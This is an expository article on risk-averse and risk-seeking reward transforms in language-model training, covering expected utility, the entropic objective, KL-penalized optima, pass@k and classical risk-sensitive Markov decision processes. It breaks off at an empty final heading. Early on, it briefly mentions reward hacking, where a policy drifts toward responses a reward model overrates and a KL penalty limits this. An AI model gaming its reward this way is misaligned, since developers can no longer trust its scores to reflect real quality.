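# Risk Aversion and Risk Seeking from Transformed Rewards in Language-Model Training

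## Expected utility, risk attitudes and how language models are trained on rewards

In economics, risk aversion is the preference for a guaranteed payoff over a gamble with the same average payoff, and risk seeking is the opposite preference. Both ideas apply to training language models because their output is random, so the same question can get a good response one time and a bad one the next. Developers grade each response with a number, called a reward, and usually train the model to get the highest average reward. A model whose responses are all middling can have the same average as one whose responses range from excellent to terrible.

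A developer can break that tie with a reward transform, an increasing function u applied to the reward of each sampled response before averaging. If u is concave (steep at the bottom, flatter at the top), a drop in reward lowers the average more than an equal rise increases it, so training becomes risk-averse. If u is convex, the rise has the larger effect, and training becomes risk-seeking. Either can be sensible. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few; a doctor may reasonably choose a milder one. Risk-seeking makes sense for someone who asks a model for a hundred attempts at a proof and can check each of them, because one correct proof is enough.

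### Policies, rewards and the training objective

A language model in this setting is called a policy, written π. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but reward training usually scores the finished text, so one can treat the whole response as a single action with a single payoff.

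The payoff may come from a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, itself usually a modified language model, to the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard form, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

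P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of zero means that judges are equally likely to prefer either response, and a gap of about 2.2 means that nine judges in ten prefer the first. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the training that came after.

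Mathematics and programming allow a checked reward instead. A program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code, and returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The average checked reward on a prompt is the success rate p, the probability that one sampled response is correct. Current training recipes often use both checked rewards and reward models. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was trained for a long phase on checkable problems, then in a later phase on a mix of these and scores from reward models.

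Whatever its source, the reward changes the model through the policy gradient. Let J be the expected reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives the formula for the case where the whole response counts as one action:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

The formula follows because expected reward is a sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over responses, only π depends on the model's parameters, and ∇π equals π ∇log π. In practice, the algorithm samples some responses, computes the parameter change that would make each one more likely, and weights that change by the reward. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the expected gradient and can make the estimate less noisy. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The weight doesn't have to be the raw reward, and if u(r)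 replaces r, the same method maximizes E[u(r)].

Most versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Let π0 be the reference policy, the model before reward training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the objective as

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π0),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π0(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, and τ > 0 sets the price of divergence. The penalty is there because a learned reward is imperfect. Pushed hard enough, the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, and keeping it near π0 limits the damage. With checked rewards that worry is smaller, and Lambert reports that many reasoning recipes now switch the penalty off altogether; *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)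 names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models whose developers left it out. Where the penalty remains, the ideal trained policy has an exact formula in terms of π0, u and τ, which the next section derives.

### Utility, certainty equivalents and the curvature of u

This work draws on expected utility theory from economics, in which a person ranks gambles over money by the average of u(payoff) rather than by the average payoff. The utility function u gives the value of each amount to that person. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choice between gambles, so attitudes to risk depend only on how u curves.

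Suppose a policy's responses to some prompt earn reward 0 half the time and reward 2 the other half, for a mean of 1. How this policy compares with one that always earns exactly 1 depends on u. We can quantify the comparison with the certainty equivalent, the sure reward c that is worth as much as the gamble, so that u(c) = E[u(r)].

| Transform u(r) | Average of u over the gamble | Certainty equivalent | −u''/u' |
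|---|---|---|---|
| √r (concave) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1/(2r) |
| r (linear) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r² (convex) | 2 | 1.41 | −1/r |

Under the linear transform, which is ordinary training, the gamble is worth the same as a sure reward of 1. It is worth only 0.5 under the square root and more than 1.4 under the square.

Jensen's inequality guarantees the direction of these results for any gamble. If u is concave, then E[u(r)] ≤ u(E[r]), and if u is convex, the inequality reverses. A concave curve lies on or below its tangent at the mean reward, so the average of u is at most the average height of the tangent, which is u(E[r]). If u is also increasing, the certainty equivalent is therefore never above the mean.

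The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u''(r)/u'(r), measures how strongly u bends. It divides by the slope because doubling u doubles u'' without changing any choice. The coefficient is positive for risk-averse transforms and negative for risk-seeking ones. Pratt, in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013), connected it with the premium a person would pay to avoid a small risk. For a small spread of rewards around a mean m, the certainty equivalent is approximately m minus half the coefficient at m times the variance. The coefficient also allows comparisons between transforms for risks of any size. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, sets out three equivalent conditions on two utility functions: the first is a concave transform of the second, the first has the higher coefficient at every point, and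 the first gives a lower or equal certainty equivalent for every gamble.

### The entropic objective and other summaries of a spread

For the square root and the square, the Arrow-Pratt coefficient changes along the scale, so the attitude to a given spread depends on where it sits. Exponential functions are the exception among curved transforms. With u(r) = exp(ηr) for η > 0, or −exp(ηr) for η < 0, the coefficient is −η at every reward. The certainty equivalent under this utility is the entropic objective:

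(1/η) log E[ exp(ηr) ].

Positive η makes it risk-seeking and negative η risk-averse. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, expand it for small η as

E[r] + (η/2) Var[r] + terms of order η².

When η is close to 0, the entropic objective is approximately the mean plus a bonus for variance if η is positive, or minus a penalty if η is negative. Higher moments also matter when η is farther from 0. The gamble between 0 and 2 has variance 1. At η = 0.1, the expansion gives 1.05, which is almost exactly the certainty equivalent. At η = 1, the expansion gives 1.5, while the exact certainty equivalent is 1.43. At η = −1, the exact certainty equivalent is 0.57.

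Noorani and colleagues also state a dual form of the entropic objective. For negative η, the objective equals the lowest value an adversary can reach by shifting probability towards bad outcomes, where the value is the average reward plus a penalty of 1/|η| for each unit of KL divergence. For positive η, it equals the highest value a helper can reach by shifting probability towards good outcomes, with a penalty of 1/η per unit subtracted from the average reward. A large |η| makes the penalty for these shifts small.

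*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropic objective for mathematical reasoning and lists its limits: the minimum reward as η goes to −∞, the mean as η goes to 0, and the maximum as η goes to +∞. On the same gamble, η = 10 already gives 1.93 out of a possible 2. The limits at infinite η make poor training targets, however. A language model ordinarily gives every response some probability, so the highest reachable reward is the same for a good policy and a bad one, and training cannot improve it. Only a finite η distinguishes a policy that often finds the best response from one that almost never does.

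The entropic objective is one risk measure, a rule that turns a whole distribution of outcomes into one number, and language-model researchers use several others. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the gamble with α = ½, it is 0. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a model with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% success rate gives a pass@10 of about 65%. Max@k extends pass@k to graded rewards by taking the expected highest reward among k samples. For the gamble, it rises from 1 with one draw to 1.5 with two. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training.

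### Why the spacing of rewards is in doubt

Learned rewards do not come on a scale whose units everyone trusts. If they did, maximizing the average would be the natural default and a transform would need special justification. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any increasing transform of a reward model preserves its ranking of responses. Yet the average depends on the spacing between scores. For example, if annotators rank three responses A over B over C and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, a policy that always gives B has the same average reward as one that gives A and C equally often. Without changing the ranking, raising B's score to 1.5 gives the first policy the higher average, and lowering it to 0.5 gives the second policy the higher average.

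The spacing does have a basis in data, though, because the Bradley-Terry model infers it from how often people choose one response over another. *ResponseRank* (2025) defends the resulting gaps as meaningful measures of preference strength, arguing in part that training on these rewards would hardly work as well as it does if only their order were meaningful and the gaps were noise. But the size of the gaps depends on an assumption about the noise in people's comparisons. In the general model in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a link function encodes this assumption and converts a score gap into a choice probability. The gap behind a 99% preference is 2.1 times the gap behind a 90% preference with the logistic link of Bradley-Terry, but 1.8 times with a link based on the normal distribution. Enough comparisons could decide between the two links, but Whitfill and Slocum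 (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which cannot reveal a frequency.

Whitfill and Slocum raise a deeper problem that more data would not fix. Choice frequency measures how reliably people notice a difference, which may not match how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as about equally large. To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these valuations predicted held-out valuations with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Some advantage was expected,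 since only the first model had been trained on valuations, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the valuations also had a more peaked distribution with thinner tails than the logistic distribution that, they argue, Bradley-Terry implies.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that training on rankings alone can give results far below the best achievable. They model training as choosing which of a model's existing capabilities to apply to each query. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every training method falls short on some true utility function by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of capabilities. This is a worst-case result and does not predict how a typical run will perform. The shortfall arises because a strategy can come second on many queries and still be the best overall, but a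 ranking does not show how narrowly it lost.

One possible response is to ignore the spacing between rewards and keep only their order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models are more reliable at ranking two responses than at measuring how much better one is, and they replace the scores in each GRPO group with evenly spaced ranks from 2 down to −2. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarization and chat. In the summarization run with the largest model, the rank-based method had matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and an AI judge preferred its responses to those of the finished GRPO model 52% of the time. Part of this speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues' own theorem implies that, with groups of eight, ranks make the expected square of the random part of each update about 1.7 times as large, and they link larger gradients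 to faster movement away from the earlier policy. Using ranks also still involves choosing a scale, since even spacing treats a tiny difference between two excellent responses the same as the drop from a decent response to a harmful one.

With checked rewards, there is no such doubt about what the numbers mean, since 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. The case for a different objective comes instead from how people use the model. Jiang and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary reward training raised the success rate of a single response while pass@k stagnated or fell below that of the untrained model. Someone who can make many attempts and recognize a correct one may be worse off after such training, even though the average success rate rose.

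## When transforming a reward changes the trained model

Replacing r with u(r) doesn't change the trained model in the simplest setting, but it can in others, depending on the rest of the objective and on what the model can learn.

### Without a penalty, every increasing transform has the same optimum

Suppose that there is no KL penalty, that each response has a fixed reward, and that the policy is unrestricted, meaning that it can assign any probabilities at all to the responses to each prompt. For one prompt, the objective is

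E[u(r)] = Σ π(y | x) u(r(x, y)), summed over all responses y.

This expression is linear in the policy because it is an average of fixed numbers, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on responses with the highest u(r). If u is strictly increasing, these are also the responses with the highest r, however u curves. The square root and the square therefore have the same optimum as the raw reward.

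Risk attitudes matter when someone must choose between a gamble and a middling sure payoff. If the largest prize is available for certain, a cautious person and a gambler would both take it. An unrestricted policy has that option because it can give its best response every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this optimum is undesirable even when the reward is perfectly accurate, because a model that always gives one response no longer has a useful distribution over texts. When several responses tie for the highest reward, as correct solutions to a mathematics problem do, the objective does not determine a single policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that repeats one correct solution scores the same as a policy that varies among them. The training process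 then determines which optimal policy the model reaches. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges, under regularity conditions, to the optimal policy, among those the model can represent, that is closest in KL divergence to the starting policy.

### With a KL penalty, the transform matters

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is E[u(r)] − τ KL(π ‖ π0). To find its maximum, define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

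π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp(u(r(x, y))/τ) / Z, where Z = E under π0 of exp(u(r)/τ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the definition gives u(r) = τ log(π*/π0) + τ log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in π0 cancel, leaving

E[u(r)] − τ KL(π ‖ π0) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman uses this result for the raw reward, as do Korbak and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues use it for transformed rewards.

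Training multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities under π0 by exp((u(r₁) − u(r₂))/τ). Adding a constant to u therefore has no effect, and doubling u has the same effect as halving τ. Making u nonlinear widens some reward gaps relative to others, which no change in τ can do. All transforms produce the same policy only in the limit as τ goes to 0, when the policy gives just the highest-reward responses, in the proportions they had under π0.

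### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 2 and 4, and the reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The log-sigmoid centred at 2, u(r) = log σ(r − 2), is a concave transform that a later section derives. It turns the rewards into about −2.13, −0.69 and −0.13.

| Reward used | τ | P(reward 0) | P(reward 2) | P(reward 4) | Mean raw reward | KL from π0 |
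|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (π0) | – | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.20 | 0 |
| raw | 1 | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| log-sigmoid | 1 | 0.171 | 0.575 | 0.253 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| log-sigmoid | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.448 | 0.541 | 3.06 | 0.92 |
| raw | 1.99 | 0.214 | 0.467 | 0.319 | 2.21 | 0.26 |

At τ = 1, the supposedly risk-averse transform leaves the worst response three times as likely as the raw reward does. Besides making the reward scale nonlinear, the transform cuts the gap between the worst and best rewards from 4 to 2. Because the penalty for diverging from π0 stays the same, the smaller gap keeps the policy closer to π0, where the worst response is common.

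Lowering τ to about 0.36 for the log-sigmoid restores the lost pressure and brings the KL divergence back to 0.92, the same as for the raw reward. With the divergences equal, the remaining difference comes from curvature alone. The log-sigmoid puts less probability on both extremes and more on the middle response. We can also match the divergences by raising τ to 1.99 for the raw reward, which lowers its divergence to 0.26, the value for the log-sigmoid at τ = 1. The log-sigmoid again puts less probability on both extremes.

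Two transforms should therefore be compared at equal KL divergence, not equal τ. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), training with a KL penalty and training with a cap on the divergence have the same solutions when τ and the cap correspond. Matching the divergence thus gives both transforms the same budget for moving away from π0. Wang and colleagues trained each version at several values of τ and reported results across KL levels, which allows this comparison.

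For a given budget, the raw reward achieves the highest possible mean reward, by definition. In the example, the log-sigmoid lowers the mean by 0.05 and the standard deviation of the reward from 1.20 to 1.04. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.05. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves more generally that a policy that stays within the budget and nearly matches the best mean reward must be close to the optimal policy. Much of a transform's apparent effect may be a change in strength, which a developer could get more simply by adjusting τ.

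### The best achievable value is an entropic value of the reference policy

The derivation also shows how much training can achieve. When π = π*, the objective equals τ log Z, which for the raw reward is

τ log E under π0 of exp(r/τ).

This is the entropic objective from the previous section, applied to the reference policy with η = 1/τ. In the example with τ = 1, it equals 2.19, which is the trained policy's mean reward of 3.11 minus the penalty of 0.92. The reference policy's mean reward is 1.20. KL-penalized training performs the same optimization as the helper in the entropic objective's dual form.

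Spread in the reference policy therefore helps, even when the developer uses no transform. At τ = 1, a reference policy that matches the earlier gamble between 0 and 2 allows a best value of 1.43, while one that always earns 1 allows only 1, because it gives training nothing to select among. Training on the raw reward still counts only the mean reward of the trained policy's own outputs, not their spread.

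### Shared parameters, limited capacity and unfinished training

Even without a penalty, a transform matters if the model cannot reach the unrestricted optimum, or has not reached it yet. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps with one can hurt with another. Suppose that experts and beginners are equally common among users, and that their questions don't reveal which group they belong to. A plain style of explanation earns 2 from everyone, while a technical style earns 4 from experts and 0 from beginners. No available policy earns 4 from everyone, so choosing the technical style is a gamble. Both styles have an average raw reward of 2. Taking the square root of each reward favors the plain style, with an average of 1.41 against 1, and squaring each reward favors the technical style, with an average of 8 against 4.

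Dymetman gives an example of a limited-capacity model small enough to compute exactly. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first digit equals the last. Each digit's probability can depend only on the digit just before it, so the model cannot look back at the first digit when it writes the last. An unrestricted policy with a small τ would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences. The restricted policy, trained at τ = 0.2, puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous digit. At τ = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. Doubling the reward is equivalent to halving τ, so even this transform, which has no curvature, would shift most of the model's probability from three answers to one.

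In practice, training usually stops before it converges, and in that case the transform affects both its speed and its direction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that rank every pair of responses correctly. For a single prompt, such a model's scores are an increasing transform of the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the policy's likely responses receive almost equal scores, which makes the gradient tiny. More generally, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores under the starting policy, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The theorem about perfect rankings assumes a simplified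 policy with a separate parameter for each response, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same dependence on variance.

A transform can also determine where training ends up. Jiang and colleagues tested a choice among 100 options, where the best reward was 1.0 and a separate, lower peak was 0.6. They started the policy tightly concentrated on the lower peak. Ordinary training and the entropic objective with small η both settled at 0.6, while the entropic objective with η of 4 or more reached 1.0. All these objectives have the same unrestricted optimum, but training takes different paths because an ordinary gradient step favours options that are already common. A common option that is merely better than average can gain so much probability that a rare, superior option becomes less likely. A large enough η prevents this by giving the highest reward a much larger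 weight.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and transforms outside the average

All the transforms so far act on each response's reward, inside the average over samples. With right-or-wrong rewards this cannot produce any risk attitude. The reward takes only the values 0 and 1, and a straight line passes through any two points, so every transform has the form

u(r) = u(0) + [u(1) − u(0)] r.

The constant has no effect, and the factor in brackets only rescales the reward. The square root and the square leave rewards of 0 and 1 unchanged, so they don't rescale them. GRPO cancels any rescaling because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group.

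To introduce curvature, a function must be applied to each prompt's success rate p, after rewards are averaged over responses. The objective is then the average over prompts of h(p), for some increasing h. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) and *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both analyse training in this form. By the chain rule, the gradient for a prompt is h'(p) times the gradient of its success rate, so h'(p) is the prompt's weight. A concave h gives more weight to hard prompts, where p is low, and a convex h gives more weight to easy ones. A later section covers some standard algorithms that have a curved h built in.

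A similar invariance result holds here. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that the choice of h doesn't matter if the policy is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, because a success rate of 1 on every prompt maximizes every h. The choice also makes no difference when there is only one question. They see no general reason to prefer a curved h to plain p, and they consider its practical effect across many questions hard to guess. They also point out that an outside transform is limited in practice because it depends on a success rate that training has to estimate, whereas an inside transform needs only one response at a time. If an algorithm computes its weights from M responses per question, the h it maximizes on average is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. This polynomial can exactly match pass@k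 if M is at least k, but it can only approximate a logarithm.

A KL penalty makes h matter even for an unrestricted policy. Setting the derivative of h(p) − τ KL(π ‖ π0) to zero gives, for each prompt,

π*(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) exp(h'(p*) r(x, y)/τ),

where p* is the success rate after training. Within a prompt, this multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(h'(p*)/τ) and leaves the correct responses in the same proportions to one another as before. The curvature of h decides only how strongly training acts on one prompt compared with another.

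### Risk-seeking over samples, concave over success rates

Pass@k corresponds to h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, whose slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 samples all fail, which, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues note, is the only case where one more success changes the outcome. For the entropic objective, right-or-wrong rewards give

h(p) = (1/η) log(1 − p + p e^η), with slope h'(p) = (e^η − 1) / (η(1 − p + p e^η)).

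Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* that the same factor applies exactly in every sampled group, with p as the fraction of correct responses. The entropic weight on each response is the ordinary weight (its reward minus the group mean) multiplied by this factor.

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
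| Pass@4 | 2.92 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Entropic, η = 2 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Entropic, η = −2 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.95 |

Pass@k and the entropic objective with positive η are the standard risk-seeking objectives, but both are concave in the success rate p because their weights fall as p rises. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Their average success rates are equal, but the average pass@4 is 94% for the first model and 50% for the second. When a set of samples is scored by its best member, further successes on a problem add almost nothing after the first, so a model scores higher by spreading its successes over many problems. With negative η, the entropic objective is risk-averse over samples, convex in the success rate, and gives the most weight to prompts that the model already solves.

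*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that KL-penalized training on max@k has the same optimum as ordinary training on a transformed reward whose slope at r is k F(r)^(k−1). F(r) is the probability that a response from the optimal policy earns at most r. This slope has two effects. Within a prompt, F rises with r, so the transform is convex and therefore risk-seeking. Across prompts, F at a given reward is lower where the policy does well, so training pushes less on easy prompts. When rewards are only 0 or 1, F between them is the optimal policy's failure rate, 1 − p*, and the slope reduces to the pass@k weight.

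Matrenok and colleagues also give an equation for the success rate that KL-penalized pass@k training should reach. By this equation, with k = 4 and τ = 0.5, pass@4 training reaches 24% on a prompt where the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time, while ordinary training reaches 7%. On a prompt where the reference policy succeeds 80% of the time, pass@4 training reaches only 81%, while ordinary training reaches 97%. For any τ, ordinary training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, so lowering τ would not reproduce this pattern. A τ low enough to bring ordinary training to 24% on the hard prompt would bring it to 99% on the easy one.

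The words risk-averse and risk-seeking are therefore ambiguous unless one says what the curve applies to. Jiang and colleagues call their entropic method risk-seeking, while *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method risk-averse, though both are meant to shift training towards hard problems. *RiskPO* applies the curve to another quantity. It groups several questions into a bundle, adds up the scores of one response to each, and puts extra weight on the lowest-scoring bundles. The paper argues that this strengthens the training signal from hard problems. But if the questions in a bundle are drawn independently, the distribution of the total depends only on the average success rate over all questions, so raising the success rate of a hard question by one point has the same value as doing so for an easy one. An objective favours hard questions only if it is concave in each question's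 own success rate, so the reported improvements over GRPO probably have another source.

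## Exponential utility in classical reinforcement learning

Researchers applied exponential utility to sequential decisions half a century before developers applied it to language models, and the risk in those early problems came from the environment. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state s, chooses an action a, earns a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The return R, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, is random because the same action can lead to different states. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximized the certainty equivalent of the return under exponential utility, which is the entropic objective (1/η) log E[exp(ηR)]. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, specialists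 regard the 1972 paper as the field's first, and many still use "risk-sensitive" to mean this objective specifically.

### The multiplicative Bellman equation

An agent that maximizes expected return can plan backwards from the end of the episode. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the average value of the states that may follow, a rule known as the Bellman equation. Backward planning also works for exponential utility, because the exponential of a sum is a product: exp(η(r₁ + r₂)) = exp(ηr₁) exp(ηr₂). Let W(s) be the expected value of exp(η × remaining return) when the agent acts optimally from s onward. For η > 0,

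W(s) = max over a of exp(η r(s, a)) Σ P(s' | s, a) W(s'),

where the sum runs over next states and W = 1 at the end of the episode. For η < 0 the maximum becomes a minimum, because exp(ηR) is then smallest for the largest returns. Taking the logarithm and dividing by η turns W into a certainty equivalent V, in units of reward:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/η) log Σ P(s' | s, a) exp(η V(s')) }.

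Suppose an episode starts with a fair coin toss. Tails gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. After heads, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. With η = −1, the sure reward has W = exp(−1) = 0.37 and the gamble has W = (1 + exp(−4))/2 = 0.51. The agent minimizes W, so it takes the sure reward. At the start, W is the average of 0.37 and exp(−3) = 0.05, or 0.21, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 1.57. An agent that maximized expected return would gamble after heads, since the gamble has a mean of 2.

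Howard and Matheson used this kind of backward calculation for processes of limited length. For processes that never end, they looked for the fixed policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step. Under a fixed policy, each step multiplies W by the same matrix, whose entries are transition probabilities times exp(ηr). In the long run, W grows or shrinks at a constant rate set by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that this result assumed every fixed policy can eventually lead from any state to any other. Without that assumption, the long-run value can depend on the starting state.

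### Why exponential utility is consistent over time

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if an agent that solves it again partway through, after seeing some of the random outcomes, still finds the original plan optimal. Exponential utility has this property when there is no discounting. Rewards already earned multiply exp(ηR) by the same factor for every possible continuation, so they don't change which continuation is best. Random events also preserve time consistency. In the coin example, the choice after heads affects the value at the start only through W after heads, so the best choice after heads is also the best one to plan in advance.

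CVaR can violate consistency when random events occur during an episode. Rewards already earned don't cause violations, since adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises CVaR by that amount. In the coin example with α = ½, if the agent plans to take the sure payoff, the return is 1 or 3, and the worst half of outcomes averages 1. If it plans to gamble, the return is 0 a quarter of the time, 3 half the time and 4 a quarter of the time. The worst half then consists of all the 0s and half of the 3s, which average 1.5, so at the start the agent plans to gamble. But once the coin has come up heads, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages 0, and the agent prefers the sure 1. Its preference changes because the worst half of all episodes contains different outcomes from the worst half of those that begin with heads.

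An agent can stick to its original plan if it keeps track of more than the current state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a method that adds the reward earned so far to the state and fixes a threshold at the start. This makes the problem larger. Limiting variance is harder still. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*, cite a proof that finding the exact best policy under such a limit is NP-hard even in a known environment, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

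Many reinforcement-learning methods discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. This breaks consistency even for exponential utility. In an example that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from a 1976 paper by Jaquette, γ is ½, η is −1, and the agent chooses between two gambles at every second step. Gamble A gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Gamble B gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. A has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4, but its certainty equivalent is only 0.68, against 1.10 for B. When the agent plans from the start, discounting cuts the rewards of the second choice to a quarter, and the agent is nearly indifferent to small risks. In undiscounted units, the certainty equivalents for that choice become 1.52 for A and 1.26 for B. The best plan is therefore to choose B first and A every time after that. But an agent that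 replans at the second choice no longer discounts that choice's rewards, so it picks B again.

Applying the entropic formula separately at each step, with discounting in between, restores consistency, but the answer is then B every time. The difficulty is still a research topic. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that existing methods typically convert the discounted problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous state, which they must then approximate.

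### Learning from single outcomes

Howard and Matheson's calculations require the transition probabilities. A reinforcement-learning agent usually doesn't know them and has to learn from experience. To estimate an average, it can use the update

v ← v + λ(x − v),

where x is the latest outcome, λ is a small step size, and x − v is the prediction error. The same approach fails for V under exponential utility because the logarithm sits outside the average, as Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain. A single outcome x gives the estimate (1/η) log exp(ηx), which is just x, so averaging such estimates recovers the ordinary mean.

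Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by transforming the prediction errors instead of the return. They developed the approach further in 2002. They multiply positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. When κ is positive, a negative error changes the estimate more than a positive error of the same size. For the earlier gamble between 0 and 2, the upward and downward updates to the estimate v balance when (1 − κ)(2 − v) = (1 + κ)v, which gives v = 1 − κ. The estimate is the mean at κ = 0 and approaches the worst outcome as κ goes to 1. Neuneier and Mihatsch prove that the values converge, though more slowly as κ nears −1 or 1.

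They tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. They simulated 10,000 runs from a starting point where a crash was likely. Agents trained with κ at 0.2 or 0.4 had fewer losses than the risk-neutral agent, and the gains did not differ significantly. At κ = 1 the agent never bought the stock, because the price always had some chance of falling.

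The resulting values do not correspond to exponential utility. For example, doubling every reward doubles v, whereas under exponential utility it makes the agent behave as if η had doubled. Delétang and colleagues replace the abrupt switch between the two multipliers with a smooth weight, 2σ(η(x − v)), and prove that the estimate settles at the exact certainty equivalent if outcomes are normally distributed. For other distributions, the estimate can be wrong. On the gamble between 0 and 2 with η = −1, it settles at 0.44, while the certainty equivalent is 0.57.

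Asymmetric learning is also used in psychology. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied a general utility function to prediction errors, and the resulting model fit people's choices significantly better than the standard model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still includes a model with separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected.

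*Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) gave an algorithm that learns under exponential utility without a model of the environment, with a proof that it converges. Neuneier and Mihatsch thought such an algorithm was impossible. Learning without a model probably works here because W in the multiplicative equation is an ordinary average of exponentials, which single outcomes can estimate without bias. The drawback is the numerical range of exp(ηR), which spans 43 orders of magnitude when η = 1 and returns lie between 0 and 100.

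### The gradient of the entropic objective

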